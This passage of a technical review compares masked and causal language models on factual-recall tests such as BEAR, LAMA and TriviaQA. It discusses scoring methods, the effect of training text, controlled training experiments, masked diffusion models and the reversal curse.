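| OPT-13B | Causal | 13 billion | 45.4 | 43.5 |
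| Llama 2 13B | Causal | 13 billion | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| OPT-30B | Causal | 30 billion | 47.9 | 45.8 |

Wiland and colleagues describe a slight advantage for masked models, which can be seen in the table by comparing models of about the same size and leaving out XLM-RoBERTa. Among models with 109 to 137 million parameters, the masked ones average 17.4% and the causal ones 15.0%. Among those with 335 to 355 million, the averages are 20.7% and 19.3%.

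The lead in the smaller group depends largely on GPT-2, since RoBERTa-base and OPT-125M have the same number of parameters and the same score. In the larger group, OPT-350M scores within 0.3 points of BERT-large across all facts and 2.0 points higher on one-to-one relations. Only RoBERTa-large clearly outscores the causal models of its size. The standard errors over the three templates are 0.4 to 0.8 points for these eight models, so several of the differences are too small to interpret.

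Adding XLM-RoBERTa would eliminate the masked models' average lead in the larger group. But that would not be a fair test of masked training, because XLM-RoBERTa learned from text in many languages, while BEAR is in English and focuses on names common in English. Its low scores are better read as evidence that the choice of training text can lower a masked model's score by several points.

The effect of training text and date is even clearer among the causal models. Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B are nearly the same size and came out about a year apart, but Llama 2 7B scores 18.6 points higher. OPT-1.3B beats GPT-2 XL by 5.3 points with fewer parameters. None of these differences involves the choice between masked and causal training, and all are larger than the masked models' lead of 1.4 or 2.5 points.

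The table also can't show how larger masked models would do. The largest masked model in it has 561 million parameters, whereas every model that scores above 50% has at least 2 billion.

### LAMA's facts with sentence scoring

Wiland and colleagues also applied sentence scoring to T-REx, using the relations and templates it shares with BEAR. The models scored higher on T-REx than on BEAR, and the differences between them were larger. Wiland and colleagues suggest that T-REx favours models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT, over models that were not, such as GPT-2, because many of its subjects rarely appear outside Wikipedia.

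As an example, they note that BERT-base did very well on manufacturers in T-REx but much worse on those in BEAR. This example fits another explanation at least as well, because most product names in LAMA contain the manufacturer's name, as Poerner and colleagues found, and BEAR excludes such facts. The smaller differences on BEAR may therefore come from removing easy guesses as well as from reducing the overlap with Wikipedia.

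*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that runs BEAR and can track a model's score during training. Its results for BERT-base separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of the facts tested. On T-REx, BERT-base scored 31.3% by filling the blank and 40.5% by ranking sentences. The second score is close to the model's scores in earlier tests that restricted the answers by type. On BEAR, also by ranking sentences, it scored 18.4%.

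The two methods differed more after further training. Ploner and colleagues trained BERT-base on scientific abstracts from a series of fields and repeated the test after each stage. After the first stage, the model kept 24% of its original T-REx score when it filled the blank and 72% when it ranked sentences. After the fourth, it kept 4% and 39%, respectively.

At the end of training, the model's top three completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented", none of which is a language. The model had picked up the style of the abstracts, in which "is" often comes before such words. It couldn't make this error on a test that ranks only sentences with languages in them. The ranking score fell too, so the model had probably lost some facts, though far fewer than the blank-filling score suggests.

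This example matters for comparing masked and causal models because a model's training text also affects which words it predicts after a template. Some of GPT-2's errors on LAMA may have been similar to BERT's prediction of "considered", and ranking sentences would remove them.

### Wikipedia in the training text

BEAR reduces the advantage of models trained on Wikipedia, but Wiland and colleagues acknowledge that it probably still favours them, because its facts come from Wikidata and the subjects chosen have popular Wikipedia pages.

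Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, show how large the effect can be. They trained eight causal models from scratch on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia and nothing else. The table compares two of these models with models of similar size from the 2024 test:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Training text | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Causal | 355 million | Web pages without Wikipedia | 19.0 |
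| GPT-2 design, new training | Causal | 355 million | Wikipedia | 30.4 |
| Llama design, new training | Causal | 360 million | Wikipedia | 34.4 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | Wikipedia and books | 19.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | Web pages, news, books and Wikipedia | 21.5 |

The GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia scores 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-2 with the same design and number of parameters. It also beats every masked model in the 2024 table. Even the smaller GPT-2 model that Christoph and colleagues trained, with 209 million parameters, scores 28.0%.

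The comparison with the original GPT-2 isn't perfectly controlled, because the training settings also differ. The choice of template could explain only a small part of the 11-point difference. According to the LM Pub Quiz website, the original small GPT-2 scores 15.0% with the first template alone, compared with 13.5% on average over all three.

BERT-large was also trained on Wikipedia, yet it scored 10.5 points lower than the new GPT-2 model. This counts against the idea that masked training is better at storing facts from a given text. However, BERT-large was trained with 2018 methods on an older copy of Wikipedia mixed with books, and its BEAR score comes from the pseudo-log-likelihood. The comparison shows that a causal model trained on the right text can do very well on BEAR, but it doesn't show how well a masked model would do with the same text and current training methods.

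Ploner and colleagues trained a masked model, RoBERTa-base, and a causal model, GPT-2, further on scientific abstracts, old books from the British Library, or WikiText-103, the Wikipedia collection that Transformer-XL had been trained on. WikiText-103 raised the BEAR score the most for both models. It was also the largest collection, though not much larger than the abstracts. Training on the abstracts improved GPT-2's answers on scientific facts, so the gains depended on what the text was about.

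Large collections of other text may contain few of BEAR's facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models like GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. They found only limited support for BEAR's facts in their sample. A model trained on such text would do badly on BEAR whether it was masked or causal.

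### How much of a BEAR score is guessing

A score of 19% or 20% is well above chance, but a model can beat chance without having stored the facts. Wiland and colleagues tested BioGPT, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. It scored 10.8%, and its larger version 13.6%. Biomedical abstracts rarely mention who recorded an album or where a footballer was born, so most of these correct answers were presumably guesses based on names and wording.

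Christoph and colleagues arrive at a similar figure in another way. For each BEAR fact, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. They then fitted a curve to the probability that a model gets a fact right when x sentences mention both:

p(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α is larger for models that learn more from each additional sentence. At x = 0, the curve gives 12% for every model. The fit is rough. For the larger GPT-2 model, the curve predicts about 55% at 1,000 sentences, but the model got 87.5% right on facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences. Some of the facts with no matching sentence must appear in the text in a form that the count missed.

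If guessing alone scores 11% to 14%, the small models in the size-matched comparison show little evidence of stored facts. The original small GPT-2 scores 13.5%, no better than the larger BioGPT. BERT-large scores 9 points above the smaller BioGPT, and GPT-2 medium scores 8 points above it. Any advantage from masked training has to appear within those few points, and a small difference in how well the models guess could hide it or be mistaken for it.

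### Whether the two sentence scores are equivalent

Unlike a causal model's log-likelihood, a masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood isn't the logarithm of the sentence's probability, because that probability doesn't break down into masked-token probabilities, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes. The two scores can therefore rank the same candidates differently.

An example from Salazar and colleagues shows how far apart they can be. GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a log-likelihood of −8.693, and RoBERTa gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.006:

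| | San | Francisco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

The models give "Francisco" nearly the same score because both use "San" to predict it. RoBERTa also uses "Francisco" to predict "San", which makes "San" almost certain. Kauf and Ivanova's correction doesn't change this, since it hides only later pieces of the same word. Names of several words, such as "Buenos Aires", therefore lower a masked model's sentence score less than a causal model's.

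The masked score also includes how well the answer predicts the subject. In "The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires", the words "Buenos" and "Aires" are each easy to predict from the other. The sentence scores lower than one with the correct answer mainly because "Uganda" is hard to predict from "Buenos Aires", the capital of Argentina.

A simplified case shows what this does to the ranking. Suppose that a sentence consists only of a subject x and an answer a. The causal score is

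log p(x) + log p(a | x)

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how probable the answer is given the subject. The masked score is

log p(x | a) + log p(a | x)

By Bayes' rule, p(x | a) = p(a | x) × p(x) / p(a). Substituting this gives

2 log p(a | x) − log p(a) + log p(x)

The masked score thus counts the link between subject and answer twice, and subtracts a penalty for answers that are common in general. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 20% as a certain person's birthplace and Monaco 10%. For people in general, it gives London 10% and Monaco 0.1%. The causal score ranks London first, because 20% is more than 10%. The masked score compares 0.2² / 0.1 = 0.4 for London with 0.1² / 0.001 = 10 for Monaco, so it ranks Monaco first. Two models with the same probabilities would therefore give different answers only because they were scored differently.

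In BEAR, every answer in a relation is correct equally often, so a penalty on common answers should usually help. This may give masked models an advantage unrelated to the facts they have stored. Real masked models won't follow the formula exactly, because their training doesn't guarantee that their separate predictions are consistent with each other, as Bayes' rule requires.

Two results fit this account. Wiland and colleagues found that counting only the answer's tokens significantly lowered accuracy for masked models, although it would save a lot of computation. The other tokens, including the subject, evidently carry information that improves the ranking. For a causal model, counting only the answer's tokens makes little difference if the answer ends the sentence, because everything before it is the same for all the candidates.

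The other result comes from the continent relation, where Ploner and colleagues measured which answers each model favours. RoBERTa-base leaned towards South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral 7B leaned towards Europe. A penalty on common answers would produce this pattern, and the small penalty for two-word names would also help "South America". However, the masked model did worse than GPT-2 in this relation (45% correct against 62%), and a single relation is weak evidence.

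The double counting may also explain why confidence matches accuracy less closely in masked models than in causal ones. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* converts BEAR scores into shares, as in the Uganda example, and treats the highest share as the model's confidence in its answer. This confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points for BERT-base and 30 for OPT-125M. The paper attributes the overconfidence of masked models mainly to the lack of a proper sentence probability.

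The formula may explain this. If a model gives two equally common answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, squaring them and dividing by the total gives 94% and 6%. The confidence then looks too high even if the original 80% was accurate. Overconfidence on BEAR is therefore not good evidence that masked models are worse at judging what they know.

A fairer test could apply a similar penalty to causal models. Ploner and colleagues already measured which continents the models score highest when the subject is a generic phrase such as "it" or "the region". Subtracting such scores would show how much of the remaining gap between masked and causal models comes from the scoring method.

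### Newer models on BEAR

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* also gives BEAR scores for 29 models, including some from 2024 to 2026. It uses five templates per relation instead of three, which lowers most of the older models' scores by a few tenths of a point. The newer causal models were further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked | 109 million | 18.1 |
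| ModernBERT-base | Masked | 149 million | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Causal | 270 million | 15.5 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Causal | 800 million | 21.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Causal | 1 billion | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Causal | 1 billion | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Causal | 9 billion | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Causal | 8 billion | 62.2 |

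ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT released in December 2024, is the most recent masked model in the test, but its new design did little for performance on BEAR. The large version beats RoBERTa-large, which is five years older, by only 0.9 points, and the base version scores below the original BERT-base.

ModernBERT does well for its size compared with the newer causal models. ModernBERT-base scores higher than Gemma 3 270M with just over half the parameters, and ModernBERT-large slightly outscores Qwen3.5 0.8B with less than half. This seems to support masked training more strongly than the 2024 results do, but the causal models' instruction training may have lowered their scores, since it teaches a model to answer requests rather than to assign probabilities to plain sentences. The instruction-trained Gemma 3 12B scores 53.9%, while the older and smaller Gemma 7B scores 62.4% without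 instruction training.

The choice of causal model also changes the result. Llama 3.2 1B scores 14 points more than Gemma 3 1B and 16 more than Qwen3.5 0.8B, although all three are causal and similar in size. Comparing ModernBERT-large with a smaller Llama model might therefore favour causal training. The test doesn't include Ettin, a 2025 family of masked and causal models trained on the same text, so no two models in the test differ only in their training objective.

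## Training masked and causal models on the same data

Isolating the effect of the training objective requires training both kinds of model on the same text. Since 2023, researchers have done this with invented biographies, small artificial datasets and up to two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Causal models did better at writing out answers of several words. Masked models did better at recalling a fact's subject when given its object, which LAMA never tested.

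### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, so they knew exactly what the training text stated about each one. Every person has six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program drew the first five at random from options that included 200 American cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies. A name therefore gives no hint of a birthplace, which rules out the guesses from names that raise scores on LAMA. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts this dataset and gives another reason to use it, which is that a model has to recall each fact because it can't infer it from the others. In the original version, the headquarters city is an exception because the employer determines it.

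Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. The birthplace sentence for the invented Anya Briar Forger is "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter causal model with GPT-2's design on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer questions, but the facts about the people in the test appeared only in the pretraining biographies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

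When the training data had one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It had still learned the text, since it predicted the first token of an attribute in a biography more than 99% of the time. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the score rose to 96.6%. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and varying only the sentence order gave 70%.

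To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal states at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the employer classifier was right only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to earlier details, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name, and a question that contains only the name lacks those details. The model's 33% accuracy on birth dates fits this account, because they always came right after the name. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

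A model can therefore repeat a fact word for word and still fail a question about it. But not every fact has to appear in several versions. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, the score on questions about people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. If ordinary text works the same way, the many descriptions of famous people help a model answer questions about obscure ones.

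### The same network with masked training

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a masked version of the network, using the same design, tokenizer and biographies. Every position could draw on the whole text, and the network had to restore 15% of the words, much as in BERT's training. The masked model had two advantages: it trained for nearly twice as many steps, and each test question had as many blanks as the answer had tokens, which revealed the answer's length.

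The masked model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other four attributes, even with varied biographies. The number of words in the answer can't fully explain the difference, because a birth date has three. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute it to whether the words of an answer predict each other.

Suppose a biography gives a birthplace as "Bellevue, WA" and training masks "Bellevue". There is only a 15% chance that "WA" is masked too, so the model can usually see the state, which narrows 200 cities to a few. The person's name may be several sentences away. Training therefore strengthens the link between city and state more than the link between city and person. A question about the birthplace masks both the city and the state, so the model has only the weaker link to use.

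The problem is worse for longer names. When training hides one word of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the chance that it also hides the other three is 0.15³, or about 0.3%, but a question about someone's university always hides all four. A causal model is trained on this case every time the text mentions the university, because it has to predict "Massachusetts" before it has any other word of the name.

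This shortcut doesn't work for birth dates, because "October" doesn't help predict the day or the year. The person's name is the only useful clue to each part. Many majors are single words, such as "Communications", so they have no neighbouring word that would help predict them either.

The masked model seems to have failed on the difficult attributes because it had not linked them to the person's name, not just because it had trouble filling several blanks. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name and trained a classifier to read the attributes from its internal state. This test doesn't require the model to fill any blanks, yet the classifier's accuracy closely followed the model's scores on the questions.

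The masked model also made less than a third as many predictions during training as the causal model, despite the extra steps, because it predicted only 15% of the words. But too little training overall should have lowered its accuracy on birth dates and majors too.

This result suggests a reason for BERT's success on LAMA, where every answer is a single token. The masked model did worst here on names of several words, and single words were among the answers it handled best. This explanation is only an inference, because Allen-Zhu and Li didn't run LAMA, and in real text neighbouring words can reveal a single word, as in "Florence, Italy". The explanation fits BERT-large's much smaller lead on BEAR, which allows names of any length, but BEAR also differs from LAMA in its facts and scoring.

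### Ettin's paired models

The biographies are a narrow kind of text, and 124 million parameters is small. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on ordinary text using Ettin, a set of paired models they built in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same design and learned from the same web pages, code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles, and differ only in training objective and direction of attention. Most pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that.

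Weller and colleagues tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, without worked examples. They did not run LAMA or BEAR. A causal model answers by continuing the text after the question. For the masked models, they placed three blanks and then a line break after the question, had the model fill the first blank, and repeated this step to build up an answer. Elsewhere they ended the text with a special end token, but the masked models were poor at judging where that token belonged.

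They also gave each finished model a further round of the opposite training, with up to 50 billion tokens. The last two columns show these converted models, which answered in the format of their final training. Scores are in per cent:

| Parameters | Masked | Causal | Causal, then masked | Masked, then causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 32 million | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
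| 68 million | 1.1 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 150 million | 1.6 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 400 million | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 billion | 7.6 | 29.3 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

The causal models score far higher at every size. At 400 million parameters, close to the size of BERT-large, the causal model answers nearly three times as many questions correctly as the masked model.

Part of this gap comes from the format, which favours causal models because they are trained entirely to generate text from left to right, while masked models get hardly any training in this. Three blanks also suggest that the answer needs about three more tokens, even when one would complete it, and an extra word can make a correct answer wrong.

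The converted models give some idea of how much the format matters. The masked model with 400 million parameters scored 6.4%, and 13.3% after a short round of causal training. That round used only about 2.5% as many tokens as pretraining, all from sources the model had already trained on, so it probably didn't teach the model many new facts. More likely, it made the model able to express facts it had already stored.

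But the answer format can't explain the whole difference. In both formats, models that started with causal training did better on TriviaQA at five of the six sizes. At 1 billion parameters, their lead reached 16 points when the models answered as causal models, and they scored 14.9% against 7.6% when the models answered with blanks. So causal pretraining helped in both formats, at least in the larger models. The causal models may have stored more facts, or stored them in a form that is easier to recall as a written answer. Many trivia answers are names of several words, and the masked model of Allen-Zhu and Li failed on such names.

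Ettin's masked models also made fewer predictions during training than its causal models, because for most of it they predicted only 30% of the tokens. Weller and colleagues use this to explain a result by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who trained on 100 billion tokens and found that causal training followed by masked training beat masked training alone on nearly every task. Weller and colleagues expected this advantage to disappear with more text, and it mostly did in their own tests of classification and search, but not on TriviaQA.

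On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the masked models outscored the causal models at every size up to 400 million parameters, where they scored 35.6% against 33.6%, but fell behind at 1 billion, with 37.3% against 39.7%. ARC tests some reasoning as well as recall, but these results suggest that masked models are at much less of a disadvantage when they don't have to compose an answer.

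Weller and colleagues say that masked models also did better on SciQ, another set of science questions. This appears to be a mistake, because their full table of results seems to swap the causal models' scores on SciQ with their scores on a test of social reasoning. In their earlier table, the causal model with 400 million parameters scored 91.8% on SciQ, and the masked model scored 65.6%.

### Masked diffusion models

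The largest Ettin model has 1 billion parameters, but masked diffusion models have extended masked training to 7 or 8 billion. Unlike BERT, they can write whole texts, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. To prepare them for this, training hides a different share of each passage, from almost none of it to almost all. The best-known examples are LLaDA-8B, which was trained this way from scratch, and Dream-7B, which its developers converted from a causal model.

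Varying the share of hidden tokens should reduce the problem with answers of several words. Let t be the probability of hiding each token in a passage, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If training hides one token of an n-token name, the probability that it hides all the others too is

∫ tⁿ dt / ∫ t dt = 2 / (n + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This gives 67% for a name of two tokens and 40% for a name of four. With a fixed share of 15%, the figures are 15% and 0.3%. The usual training objective, as set out by Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, also divides the loss on each passage by t, so heavily masked passages count for less. Weighted in this way, the probability becomes 1/n, or 50% and 25%. That is still far more practice at predicting a whole name than the masked model of Allen-Zhu and Li had.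 They didn't test a model of this kind, so their negative result may not extend to masked training in general.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied how LLaDA-8B looks up a fact. They ran the model on a statement with only the object hidden, then on the same statement with the subject hidden as well, so that the model lost the information it needed. They then copied internal states from the first run into the second to find out which ones brought the answer back. The measure is

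effect = (p_restored − p_hidden) / (p_visible − p_hidden)

where p_visible and p_hidden are the probabilities of the correct object with the subject in view and hidden, and p_restored is the probability after copying. An effect of 1 means that the copied states recover the answer completely.

| States copied from the first run | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward parts of the next eight layers | 0.78 |
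| Both | 0.94 |

Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward parts of a network process each position separately. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens in the first layer draw only on the words for the relation, 84% of that layer's effect remained. In "Dante was born in ___", LLaDA thus appears to combine "Dante" with "was born in" in the first layer, at the position of "Dante". The next eight layers use this combination to look up the birthplace.

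A causal model can't work this way, because "was born in" comes after "Dante" and can't affect the model's state at "Dante". According to earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite, the model first gathers many facts about Dante at that position, then selects the birthplace at the last position before the answer.

LLaDA relies partly on the words for the relation to look up a fact, so rewording a statement can change the result. Guo and colleagues showed this by editing facts, that is, changing a few of the model's parameters to make it give a new answer. When they fitted the edit to a single wording of a statement, LLaDA gave the new answer for 97% of the original statements but only 54% of paraphrases. Fitting the edit to several versions with parts of the relation hidden raised the figure for paraphrases to 68%. BERT may look up facts in a similar way, which would help explain why its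 answers changed so often between paraphrases, but Guo and colleagues didn't test BERT.

Several controlled comparisons of masked diffusion and causal models test abilities other than recalling facts about the world. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The causal model's stories were more fluent but less varied. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on regression, graph path-finding and Sudoku. The diffusion models were less stable to train but did better at Sudoku.

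*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also keeps the design and the data fixed and changes only the order in which a model learns to predict tokens. It points out that masked diffusion hides a new set of tokens each time the model sees a passage, so the model learns to predict the same text in many orders. This might help a model learn facts, giving it some of the benefit that Allen-Zhu and Li's causal model got from reordered sentences, but none of the experiments described here tested this on their biographies.

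### From object to subject

LAMA always hides the object, so it tests for Dante's birthplace but never for the name of someone born in Florence. A causal model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure that researchers have called the reversal curse since 2023. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace this failure to the training objective.

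Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned five models on facts stated in one direction only, then asked for them in both. One set of facts came from T-REx. Another linked parents to their children. The table shows the percentage of exact matches:

| Model | Kind | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reverse | Child to parent, reverse |
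|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Causal | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Causal | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Causal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

All five models learned the T-REx facts in the trained direction, but only the masked diffusion models could recall many of them in reverse. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream did worse than LLaDA on T-REx because it began as a causal model. The models had different pretraining, so the comparison isn't controlled, and LLaDA may have known some of these real facts before fine-tuning. But the causal models could have too, and a difference of nearly 80 points is hard to attribute to training text.

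Jeon and colleagues argue that hiding the subject during training is not enough by itself for a masked model to answer the reverse question. When "Paris" is hidden in "Paris is the capital of France", the model learns to predict it from a "France" that comes later. In the reverse question, "The capital of France is ___", "France" comes before the blank, and the model was never trained on that order.

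Their explanation uses a network with a single layer. In such a network, the support that "France" gives to "Paris" as the answer is a product:

support = α × Y(Paris, France)

Y(Paris, France) is a stored number for how strongly "France" suggests "Paris", wherever "France" stands in the sentence. The other factor, α, is the attention from the blank to the position of "France". Training a masked model to restore "Paris" in the sentence raises Y(Paris, France), and the reverse question uses the same number. Jeon and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, a blank that attends to "France" on its right tends to attend to it on its left. A causal model trained on the same sentence learns to predict "France" from "Paris", which raises Y(France, Paris) and leaves Y(Paris, France) unchanged.

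They tested this on one-layer masked and causal models with the same network width and number of training steps, trained on pairs of letters in a fixed order. The masked model recalled 34% to 56% of the pairs in the reverse order, depending on sequence length, and the causal model recalled none. The masked model's reverse recall also depended heavily on how it represented positions. In sequences of ten tokens, recall was 43% with the method LLaDA uses and 12% with the older method used in BERT, which adds a position signal to each token and so makes the stored number depend on the token's position. BERT may therefore transfer facts between word orders less well than LLaDA does.

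Reverse recall could matter even for a test like LAMA, in which the missing word is always the object. Some sentences name the object first, as in "Florence was the birthplace of Dante". A causal model learns from this to predict "Dante" after "Florence", which is little help with "Dante was born in ___". A masked model is also trained to restore "Florence" with "Dante" in view, so it can learn more of LAMA's answers from the same text. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it is probably modest for Wikipedia, where most sentences about a person name the person first.

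### One fact or two

Two experiments suggest that a masked model can recall a fact in both directions without having stored it in a form that doesn't depend on the direction of the question.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested reverse recall on invented facts, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. In their most controlled test, they trained masked and causal models from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Almost all the facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations are reversible, but 200 appeared only in the forward direction. The masked model answered all 200 reverse questions correctly, and the ordinary causal model answered almost none.

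Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that the reverse question asks for. The masked model's score fell from 100% to 0%, although it could still use the text on both sides. Context from both sides is therefore not enough without training to predict that particular entity. They also compared the model's internal states for a fact and for its reverse, and found them about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

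Guo and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by editing facts. Before any edit, LLaDA gave the new answer to 22.4% of reverse questions. After they edited only the forward direction, it gave the new answer to 95.5% of forward statements but still only 22.5% of reverse questions. When they edited both directions, using several partly hidden versions of each statement, the figure for reverse questions rose to 63.2%, which suggests that the two directions need separate changes.

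These results fit the account by Jeon and colleagues well. In that account, the model uses one number, Y(Paris, France), for every question that gives "France" and asks for "Paris", whatever the word order. It uses a different number, Y(France, Paris), for questions that give "Paris" and ask for "France". Masked training stores both numbers because it hides each name in turn. If it never hid "Paris", Y(Paris, France) would stay untrained, and reverse recall should fail as it did for Coda-Forno and colleagues.

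A causal model can also learn the reverse direction if its training text makes it practise. Coda-Forno and colleagues put a copy of each statement with some words hidden before the complete statement, and trained the model to predict only the complete one. For "Paris is the capital of France", the model first reads the sentence without "Paris" and then has to produce "Paris" with "France" already in view. The table shows reverse recall in per cent:

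| Test | Masked model | Causal model with partly hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities, both models trained from scratch | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 |

Causal models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero on all three tests. Only the first row compares the training methods fairly, because the last two compare BERT-large with Gemma 3 4B, which has about twelve times as many parameters and very different pretraining. In the first row, the partly hidden copies removed almost all of the difference between the two kinds of model without changing the causal model's left-to-right design.
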